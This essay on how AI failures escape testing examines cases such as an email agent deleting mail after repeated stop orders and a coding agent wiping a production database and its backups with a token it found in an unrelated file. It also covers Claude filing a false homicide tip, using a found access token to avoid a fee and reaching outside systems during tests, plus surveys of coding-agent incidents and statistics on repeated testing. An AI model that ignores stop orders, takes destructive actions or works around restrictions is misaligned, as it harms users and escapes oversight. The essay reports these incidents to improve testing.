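In February 2026 Yue was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her Mac mini, to sort her email. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that it had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue then connected it to her real one. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting mail anyway. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept deleting. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. TechBriefly (2026) reported that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman wrote that it deleted the entire inbox.

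Yue's explanation is that the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session reaches that limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier text with a shorter version, and here that version left out her instruction to wait. She wasn't certain that this was the only cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed something.

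If she is right about compaction, her weeks with the test inbox gave her almost no evidence about this failure, much as processing thousands of domestic invoices gives little evidence about foreign ones. The test inbox was too small to fill the model's memory, so another thousand sessions would probably have gone well too. A few sessions with a test inbox as large as the real one might have exposed the problem. She would have needed more than one because a summary may drop an instruction on only some runs.

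Yue meant to approve every deletion and noticed the failure while it was happening, so she hadn't stopped checking in the way the office manager had. But she had stopped checking whether the agent would still ask for her approval. It would also have helped to practise stopping the agent from her phone mid-task, while only test messages were at risk.

She called it a "rookie mistake", which seems harsh, because it is sensible to try an agent where it can do little damage before giving it real work. But handling a large inbox turned out to be a different task from handling a small one.

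### A deleted database

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and recent backups in nine seconds. The next day, the company's founder, Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. Railway's system didn't require confirmation. It also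 kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so the backups were deleted too.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later restored the lost data from off-site backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

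Crane doesn't say how well the agent had worked before. He attributes his trust to paying for what he considered the best model on the market, to the explicit safety rules in his project, and to the guardrails against destructive commands that Cursor advertised. PocketOS is therefore a case of overreliance, but it is unclear whether a good record made anyone less careful.

He also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, and it listed the rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about the details, since some come from the chatbot. That seems right. A model writes an explanation of its behavior the same way it writes anything else, so a fluent confession is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

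Crane could have discovered most of the danger without involving a model. He could have created a spare volume, tried to delete it with the web-address token, and tried to restore it from a backup. Each step needs roughly one trial because it involves only ordinary software. Testing the agent would have been much harder. Someone would have had to think of a situation with a mismatched credential and a powerful token the agent could find. If the agent used the token only once in 10,000 such situations, showing that the rate was no higher would have taken 30,000 clean runs. By Crane's account, Railway's chief executive replied that the deletion shouldn't have been possible and that the company had tests for this, which suggests that those tests hadn't covered the route the agent took.

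Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. Like the $5,000 payment limit in the earlier example, this would reduce the damage however often the model goes wrong. He also observes that a rule in a prompt is only advice to the model, and Yue's instruction to wait was such a rule.

### Invented sources in court filings and reports

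Invented legal citations usually do less damage than a lost database, but many more are on record. A lawyer, or someone without a lawyer, asks a model for precedents, and the model supplies a case that doesn't exist. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects legal decisions involving such material. With some exceptions, it includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented content. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

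The total grew from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). But the number of new cases per quarter has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that there weren't that many cases, "all things considered".

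Some of the fall may be due to a delay in finding cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from before 2026, but the database had only 690 in mid-December. Charlotin probably added many of the other 250 or so later, although they may all have appeared in the last two weeks of the year. The count for the latest quarter may also still rise a good deal as more cases are found.

Nobody knows how many court filings involve a language model, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the database. If lawyers used models more in the autumn than in the spring, the rate per use fell faster than the number of cases. But if judges have become less likely to comment on an invented citation, the number could fall without any improvement. The number of cases also depends on which records Charlotin can get. He told Robert that he covers American courts especially well because their records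 are easier to get.

British counts depend heavily on the definition used. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had listed 100 cases by October, including suspected ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. The 25 include other kinds of problems, such as a case in which a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement and asked for the "most tear-jerking" version.

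Most of the British cases this year involved people representing themselves, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), but lawyers have made the same mistake. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented. A senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

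It is hard to tell from such cases whether earlier success had led anyone to stop checking, because a judge needs to establish that a citation is false and has little reason to ask how many good ones the lawyer had got from the same model before. The prosecutor's case suggests that the trust may instead have come from experience with a different technology. For decades, search engines returned links to documents that somebody had written, and people may extend the trust they built up then to an AI answer at the top of the same page.

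Courts are unusually good at catching fabricated citations because the opposing side gains by looking them up and exposing them. The lawyer who wrote the filing could have done the same check in a minute or two per case. Looking up a citation is much less useful for catching subtler errors, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument, because someone has to read the judgment to find them. Better models may therefore be removing the errors that are easiest to catch while leaving some that are harder to catch.

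A consultant's report has no opposing side to check its citations. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a review of a welfare compliance system under a contract worth about A$440,000. The review cited works that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, and the government published it. In October the Associated Press reported that Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had noticed the problem because the review credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. A corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a language model, though Deloitte didn't publicly blame the model for the errors. The government department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

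The errors came to light because a reader happened to know the supposed author. Either Deloitte or the department could have found them with a quick spot check. If one reference in ten is invented, looking up 20 at random will turn up at least one invented reference 88% of the time.

### Failures that the developer missed

Anthropic tests its models, keeps transcripts of what they do and employs people to look for bad behavior, so one might expect it to catch a failure sooner than a customer would. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described several things that Claude had done on real websites. In the most widely reported case, a model sent the police a false tip about a murder.

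Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

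Claude submitted the false tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, or on 8 October by its own account. The police, who hadn't known about the tip, then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). The spam filter probably prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also removed the best chance that an officer would notice something was wrong.

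Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. As with Yue and Crane, the protection was a written instruction, and this one didn't forbid submitting forms. The test was designed to run without anyone watching each page, so supervision hadn't lapsed gradually. Running the task on saved copies of web pages and recording whatever the model tried to send would have revealed the behavior without involving the police. Anthropic has since moved some tests offline and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

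Anthropic describes most of the other actions as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

In a more serious case earlier in the year, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests online. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the activity themselves, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

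Anthropic also missed one of these incidents at first. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had an agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates models, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe.

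The wider search is reassuring about incidents of that severity, although a Claude model may overlook the same things another Claude model would. All four incidents came from tests that one outside partner had built, and about 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so those transcripts could hardly have contained such a failure. Dividing four by 481 million therefore does not show that Claude does this once in 120 million tasks. The rate must be much higher among tests with the same misconfiguration.

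### Thirty incidents with coding agents

Yue and Crane told their own stories, and journalists reported them. Yan looked for such accounts more systematically, in the public pages where users report problems with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A search found 1,161 reports, which a script ranked by whether they seemed to describe a consequential action, an expectation about what the agent was allowed to do, and an attempt to stop it or repair the damage. Yan screened the 90 highest-ranked reports that were new, along with 16 from an earlier search, and kept 28, which described 30 episodes. The last batch of 30 reports still included five new kinds of technical fault, so further reading would probably have found more.

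| Why the person's protection failed | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't cover what the person thought it covered | 17 | A "demo mode" for screen sharing switched off a user's permission settings for three days |
| It was only a written instruction | 5 | A user asked to see a list before any deletion, and the agent deleted thousands of current notes |
| The person didn't know the agent or tool could do such a thing | 5 | A user's sign-in email address ended up in ten saved versions of a project |
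| The software didn't enforce it | 3 | An agent deleted a branch although 14 rules against dangerous commands were active |

The user's expectation rested on the agent's past behavior in only one of the 30 episodes. Twelve users relied on what the product's documentation or interface led them to expect, five on an instruction they had written, and five on a setting they had configured. Seven gave no particular basis. This fits poorly with the idea that people stop checking because a model has worked well. Yan's choice of source may partly explain the result, since people file these reports to say that a product is faulty, and "it never did this before" makes a weak complaint. Past success could also make users less attentive without their mentioning it, just as the specialists who followed an agent's choices seldom named the agent when justifying them. Still, the result fits Crane's account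 and suggests that people often trust an agent because of safeguards they have never tested.

Past behavior would have been a poor guide in at least one of these episodes. A Claude Code agent had removed files by moving them to the trash, where the user could recover them. Later in the same session, when a command to move some folders failed, it permanently deleted five project folders.

In the 22 episodes where users tried to intervene and the result is known, they contained the problem fully in six, partly in eight and not at all in eight. One user typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making edits nobody had asked for. The agent stopped editing, but then reversed its changes with a command that can destroy unsaved work, without checking whether there was any. Afterwards, some users added software that checks each change before the agent makes it, or moved their rules to where the agent always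 loads them.

One researcher did all the coding, and the sample favours well-documented incidents, so the table doesn't show how common each problem is. Counting public stories doesn't give a failure rate either. Suppose the firm with 200 employees has 100 bad failures a year, employees notice half of them, and they write publicly about one in 50 of those, which produces one public story. Another firm has only 10 bad failures a year, and its employees also notice half, but they write about one in five of those, which also produces one story. A search of public reports won't find the 50 failures that nobody noticed at the first firm, though they may be the ones that most need a better test.

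The stories that spread are also unusual. Yue's story reached the news partly because Yue works on AI safety, and an accountant who lost control of an agent would probably have attracted little attention. Crane was in a dispute with two vendors when he wrote his account, so he had reason to stress their part in the loss.

Hindsight also makes the right test look obvious. Before the failure, Yue would have had to pick inbox size out of everything that might matter, including attachments, foreign languages and messages containing their own instructions. But she could have listed how her real inbox differed from the test one, and size would have been near the top of the list.

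## Tests that repeat and vary the task

Yue would have needed several trial runs with a large inbox, but Rabanser and colleagues observe that most benchmarks for agents run each task once and report one accuracy figure. Testers can't use that figure to distinguish a model that always completes the same 90% of tasks from one that completes each task 90% of the time. They have to repeat tasks to tell these models apart, and vary the tasks to find the ones a model can't do.

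### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A model that succeeds nine times in ten has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (pass@4) and a 66% chance of succeeding in all four (pass^4). Pass@k is useful when somebody can easily recognise a success. For example, a mathematician whose computer checks proofs needs only one attempt in four to work. An office manager who doesn't check the entries needs every one to be right, so pass^k is closer to what she cares about.

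Suppose a firm's invoices come in ten equally common kinds. Model C misreads one in ten invoices of each kind, while Model D misreads every invoice of one kind and none of the others.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Average pass@4 | 99.99% | 90% |
| Average pass^4 | 66% | 90% |

If the firm knew which kind of invoice D misreads, D would be easier to manage, because a clerk could enter those invoices by hand. Otherwise, D might be more dangerous, because a clerk who tests it only on the other nine kinds will never see it fail.

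Testers don't know p, so they estimate both measures from a few attempts. For example, a model might get a question right in five of six attempts. There are 15 ways to choose a set of four attempts from the six, and five of those sets contain only successes. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 5/15, or 33%. Every set includes at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%.

### Easy questions asked sixteen times

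*Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of easy questions, both repeats and varies its questions. It has 136 families of four prompts. Each family contains an original question, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models. Their strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct attempts.

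The table compares this score with the score a model would get if its errors occurred at random, which is its single-try accuracy raised to the power of 16.

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 right, if errors were random | All 16 right, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
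| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

The five best models in the study average 85.8% on the strict score. Even a model that was right 98% of the time would score only about 72% if its errors were random, so the failures must be concentrated on certain prompts.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case of a model whose results hardly ever changed when a prompt was repeated. It scored 97.8% on one try, 97.9% when at least one of four tries had to succeed, and 97.5% when all four did. Much like model D, it seems to fail about a dozen of the 544 prompts nearly every time and get the others right nearly every time. Other models were less consistent. On average, about half of a model's shortfall from 100% came from prompts it never got right in six attempts, and half from prompts it got right only sometimes.

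A user's perfect record with a model may therefore depend on which tasks they happen to have. Suppose each of the firm's 200 employees uses a model for 20 recurring tasks, and the model always fails on 2% of tasks and never on the rest. About 134 employees would have no failing task and would never see a failure, however long they used the model. If the errors were random at the same rate, each of them would see about 100 failures in a year of 5,000 uses. These 134 employees are right to trust the model with their own 20 tasks. But when one of them takes on a new task, there is a 2% chance that the model will fail on it every time, and thousands of earlier successes do not reduce that chance.

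It is also hard to guess which prompts will fail. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts. A test with a single version of each question would have missed about three in four of these families. But different companies' models often failed on the same prompt. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt, while the other three prompts caused very few failures. A firm that uses one company's model to check another's may therefore get less protection than it expects, because both can fail on the same prompt.

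A tester with a limited budget should usually prefer new cases to more repeats. Suppose the model fails on one foreign invoice in ten, and the office manager can afford 40 runs. If she runs 40 different foreign invoices once each, she has a 98.5% chance of seeing a failure. If she runs ten invoices four times each, her chance is still 98.5% if each run fails at random, but only 65% if the model always fails on certain invoices and never on others. Repeats help show whether a failure is consistent. They also help when new cases take a lot of work to prepare, since someone has to establish the right answer for each one.

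Test settings also affect the results. Many models can reason for more or less time before they answer, and longer reasoning costs more. Moving from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's single-try accuracy only from 90.9% to 95.6%, but raised its 16-attempt score from 63.1% to 80.5%. Almost all the improvement was outside visual tasks, and a few models gained nothing. A firm that tests a model at high effort and then runs it at low effort to save money may be relying on results that don't apply.

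The failure rate on easy questions is probably much lower in everyday use than in these tests, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had already failed. The everyday rate also depends on how often people use images. On the strict measure, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% for text-only families and 64% to 89% for families with images.

The scores of the best models also depend on very few questions. After removing questions that people found hard, Kelly and colleagues discarded another 115 of the remaining 251 families for problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers, leaving 136. If one faulty prompt remained and GPT-6.2 Astra "failed" it, that would lower its score by 0.7 points. A second model reviewed the answers that the grader had marked wrong and flagged 3% of them as possibly right. But this review didn't cover answers marked right,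 so it doesn't measure how many wrong answers were marked right.

### Agents that do the same task differently

An answer to a question is either right or wrong, but an agent that succeeds may do so in a different way on each run, at a different cost, or while breaking a rule. Rabanser and colleagues measure these differences with twelve metrics grouped into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
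|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How far accuracy falls when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
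| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe its violations are |

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, wrote five paraphrases of each request, and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%.

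The score for consistency of outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. A task that always fails also scores 1, so the score separates consistency from ability, which pass^k combines.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. They found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?* quotes an earlier version of the study, in which accuracy on GAIA rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, both on a scale from 0 to 1. That version covered 14 models over 18 months, according to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*. The final version added newer models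 and corrected a misstatement of the consistency calculation, so the rates may have changed, but the conclusion didn't.

Users may nonetheless encounter far fewer failures than they did two years ago. An agent that goes from never completing a task to completing it four times in five is much more useful, but its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.36. The overall score, which is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, also had limited room to rise. Most models already did very well on two of the three robustness metrics (failing tools and changed formats), which together make up two ninths of the score.

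The study gives better evidence that a successful demonstration does not reliably predict the next run. Agents that could complete a task often failed when they repeated it, even though the researchers turned off random sampling wherever the provider allowed it. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same group runs, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to do a task. Agents also handled broken tools better than reworded requests, which is a problem for firms because their employees will word requests differently.

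### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score and treat any decline in it as a separate constraint that other improvements can't offset. Including safety in the overall score would give rare severe failures too little weight. Their safety score is 1 minus the risk (the probability of a violation times its average severity), where a mild violation has a severity of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a severe one 1. An agent that wipes a database in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, eliminating these failures would raise the total by only 0.0025, and a slightly steadier running cost could raise it more.

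But the safety score can hide the same danger. An agent that commits a mild violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, because a severe violation counts only four times as much as a mild one. Assistant B's worst error cost 10,000 times as much as its ordinary ones. The scale also makes some violations look milder than they are. A language model rated each problem from 0 to 10, and its instructions described 6 to 8 as high severity, giving exposure of personal data as an example. The researchers then counted ratings of 6 to 8 as moderate, which may partly explain why they found that most violations were mild or moderate.

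A count of violations at each level of severity is more useful, and the study reports one for τ-bench. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Severe violations were rare, but each model had only 130 runs, five on each of 26 tasks. By the zero-failure bound, a model with no severe violations in that many runs could still commit them in up to 2.3% of tasks.

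### Scoring how bad each error is

To compare how bad models' errors are, Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, borrows a formula from the study of earthquakes. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, and the number N of earthquakes of at least magnitude m falls by a roughly constant factor with each step up the scale:

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

Here a reflects how many there are in total, and the slope b shows how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. For errors, a slope of 1 means that 1,000 of severity 1 or more include 100 of severity 2 or more and 10 of severity 3 or more. With a slope of 0.5, they include 316 of severity 2 or more and 100 of severity 3 or more. Two models that make the same number of errors could therefore differ tenfold in how many serious ones they make.

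Wang gave 21 open-weight models 10,000 factual questions in subjects such as law, finance and biology. The questions included many traps, so most models got more than half of the questions wrong. Other language models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4. Giving the wrong year for a major event scores 2, citing the wrong law scores 3, and inventing a court case without any sign of doubt scores 4.

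Wang's main claim is that models with the same accuracy differ in how bad their errors are. With scores based on human ratings, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points but slopes whose 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. With only the model judges, there were 31 such pairs. The leading example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both got about 59% of the questions wrong.

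| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope b | 0.655 | 1.122 |
| Errors per million questions, severity 2 or more | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| Severity 2.5 or more | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| Severity 3 or more | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| Severity 3.5 or more | 501 | 752 |

DeepSeek and Ministral made the same number of errors of severity 3 or more (about 17 each in 4,000 questions), and Ministral made more at the other levels. The slopes were a poor guide here, because they predicted that DeepSeek would make many more serious errors than Ministral.

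The slopes are misleading because Wang fitted them over different ranges of severity, starting each model's range where the formula fitted best. DeepSeek's range covers all of its errors, while Ministral's covers only those of severity 2.5 or more, where the number of errors falls faster as severity rises. Fitted to all its errors, Ministral's slope is 0.534, lower than DeepSeek's. When every model's range starts at the same severity, the slopes of between 22 and 38 pairs of models still differ if the range starts at 1.5, 2 or 2.5, but only two pairs differ if it starts at 3. Few errors are that severe, so the drop at 3 may partly reflect a lack of data.

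Simple counts support a weaker version of the claim. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B were wrong about equally often (61% and 59%), but Llama made three times as many errors of severity 3 or more. Among all pairs with similar error rates, the largest such gap was about 3.5-fold, well short of the order of magnitude that Wang describes. Some of the gap may come from the judges, which were harsher on some models than on others. In a trial with 100 answers, they flagged severe errors in about five times as many answers as a human rater did. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ in how severe their errors are, but a firm choosing between models would learn more from counting their severe errors than from the slope.

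Wang also tested whether small errors can predict serious ones. If they could, the office manager could count ordinary errors for a month and estimate how often to expect a serious one. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many errors of severity 3 or more it would make on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models slightly better than chance, but only four of the 21 were within a factor of 1.5 of the true number, and the other 17 were too low. The models made more errors at every level of severity on hard questions, and their errors on easy questions gave no way to predict that increase.

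### A test in which every failure is serious

Testers can avoid grading severity afterward by writing cases in which one particular failure would be severe. Shin (2026) did this for radiology in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*. Each of the 64 written cases described a lung nodule and a second finding that the person asking hadn't mentioned, such as a collapsed lung under pressure, which can kill within minutes. Shin gave the cases to four models and counted how often they reported the second finding.

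| Model | "Report all clinically significant findings" | "Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% |

When told to report only the nodule, no model mentioned the second finding in any case. One could object that the models were just following instructions. Shin replies that people miss things for the same reason. In an earlier experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a gorilla that researchers had added to the image. The objection is fair for the strictest instruction but less convincing for the request for a work-up, since a doctor who asks about a nodule would also want to hear about a collapsed lung.

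A test that graded only the answer about the nodule would miss this failure, however often it repeated the question. Rewording the request wouldn't help much if every version still asked about the nodule. To catch it, the request has to be broader, and the grader has to look for something the user didn't ask about. Similarly, a model might check invoice totals perfectly every time the office manager asks, without mentioning that a supplier's bank details changed last week.

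Shin generated the cases from templates, and language models judged the answers, so the percentages may not apply to real reports. The models tested are also no longer the newest. One of the seven in the wider study kept reporting dangerous findings even when the request was narrow. In a smaller test with 24 cases, a second model that read each case with an open-ended instruction reported every finding that the first had omitted. This remedy adds only one more reading per case, but a model that reports everything it notices may also raise many false alarms, and people who get too many may stop reading them.

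### What a few repeats can find

A test with few repeats has a limited chance of exposing a rare failure. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure in six attempts at a single prompt and in the 3,264 attempts each model made in *Humanity's First Exam*.

| Failure rate | Six attempts at one prompt | 3,264 attempts, if every prompt carries this risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 47% | over 99.9% |
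| 1 in 100 | 6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0006% | 0.3% |

The last column is optimistic because its figures hold only if every prompt can trigger the failure. If only one prompt in the benchmark can, the middle column applies, and six attempts will probably miss even a failure that occurs one time in ten. If no prompt can trigger it, as with Yue's small test inbox, extra attempts don't help.

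Adding more repeats soon becomes impractical. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million attempts at a prompt, a tester would need to run that prompt about three million times, or make 1.6 billion attempts across the whole benchmark. Users do make that many attempts, since they send language models billions of queries a day, as Angell and colleagues note. To find such a failure before release, testers would have to focus on the inputs most likely to cause one.

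## Estimating failures too rare to see in a test

Suppose the firm with 200 employees uses a model to find court cases that support an argument, and the model invents a case in one of every 100,000 answers. A tester could ask questions and count the invented cases, but would need about ten million answers to estimate the rate with a relative standard error of 10%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the calculation. Researchers have found ways to reduce the number of answers needed, such as extending a trend from the worst questions in a small test, sampling from a copy of the model that fails more often, or searching for questions that make the model fail.

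### Extending a trend from the worst questions

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a model's response to it shows a given behavior. For example, a model may almost never invent a case when asked about a famous ruling, but may do so once in 1,000 tries when asked about an obscure point of shipping law. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one among many more prompts. The paper is by a different group from the one that ran the adviser experiments.

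The tester first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. The conversion helps because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs. For many kinds of data, the share of cases above a high score s shrinks in a regular way, so that its logarithm follows a nearly straight line:

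log(share of prompts scoring above s) = a × s + b

The tester fits a and b to the ten highest scores in her test. To forecast the worst of n prompts, she sets the share to 1/n, solves for the score s, and converts it back into a probability.

Suppose she has measured 1,000 questions. The worst has a 0.1% chance of producing an invented case, the tenth worst has a 0.01% chance, and the eight between them lie exactly on the line. She can then fill in the last three rows of this table.

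| Number of questions | Score of the worst question | Its chance of producing an invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

If she had asked each of her 1,000 questions once, she would have had at least a 90% chance of seeing no invented case. But among 100,000 such questions, she should expect one to produce an invented case about once in every 49 times she asks it.

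Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with making dangerous substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst-query risk, or highest elicitation probability, among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores (the log-normal method), and those forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they may lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

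Most of the better method's forecasts were useful, but its average error was still 1.7 powers of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

Jones and colleagues also forecast what share of prompts would have a high chance of producing a harmful keyword, when few or no prompts in the test did. Forecasts based on the ten highest scores were off by a factor of about six or seven. The baseline was off by a factor of about 2,000 with 100 test prompts and about 11,000 with 1,000 prompts. More data made the baseline less accurate, presumably because nearly all the extra data described typical prompts.

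Because the forecast relies on ten scores, a small change in one of them can alter it substantially. If the worst of the 1,000 questions had a 0.2% chance instead of 0.1%, and nothing else changed, the forecast for 100,000 questions would rise from 2.1% to 4.9%. The method also assumes that test questions and real questions come from the same distribution. If the tester used questions about domestic law and employees start asking about foreign law, her forecast no longer applies. It also doesn't apply to attackers who change their prompts in response to the model's answers.

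Failures can come from many low-risk questions as well as from the worst one. If each of 100,000 questions had a one-in-100,000 chance of producing an invented case, asking each once would produce at least one invented case 63% of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test prompts, with an average error of 1.3 powers of ten.

Measuring the elicitation probabilities can take more answers than the forecast saves. If a model invents a case once in every 10,000 answers to a question, it takes about 100,000 answers to get ten invented cases, and 100 million to do this for 1,000 questions. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by calculating the chance of one particular harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single run. That wouldn't work well for invented cases, because a model could invent any number of them. In a smaller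 experiment, they did sample 100 to 500 answers per prompt, and three times out of four they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

Developers might also make models' failures easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that this method forecasts its worst risks more accurately. That would help a firm plan its checks, though the failures could still do as much harm.

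### Sampling from a copy that fails more often

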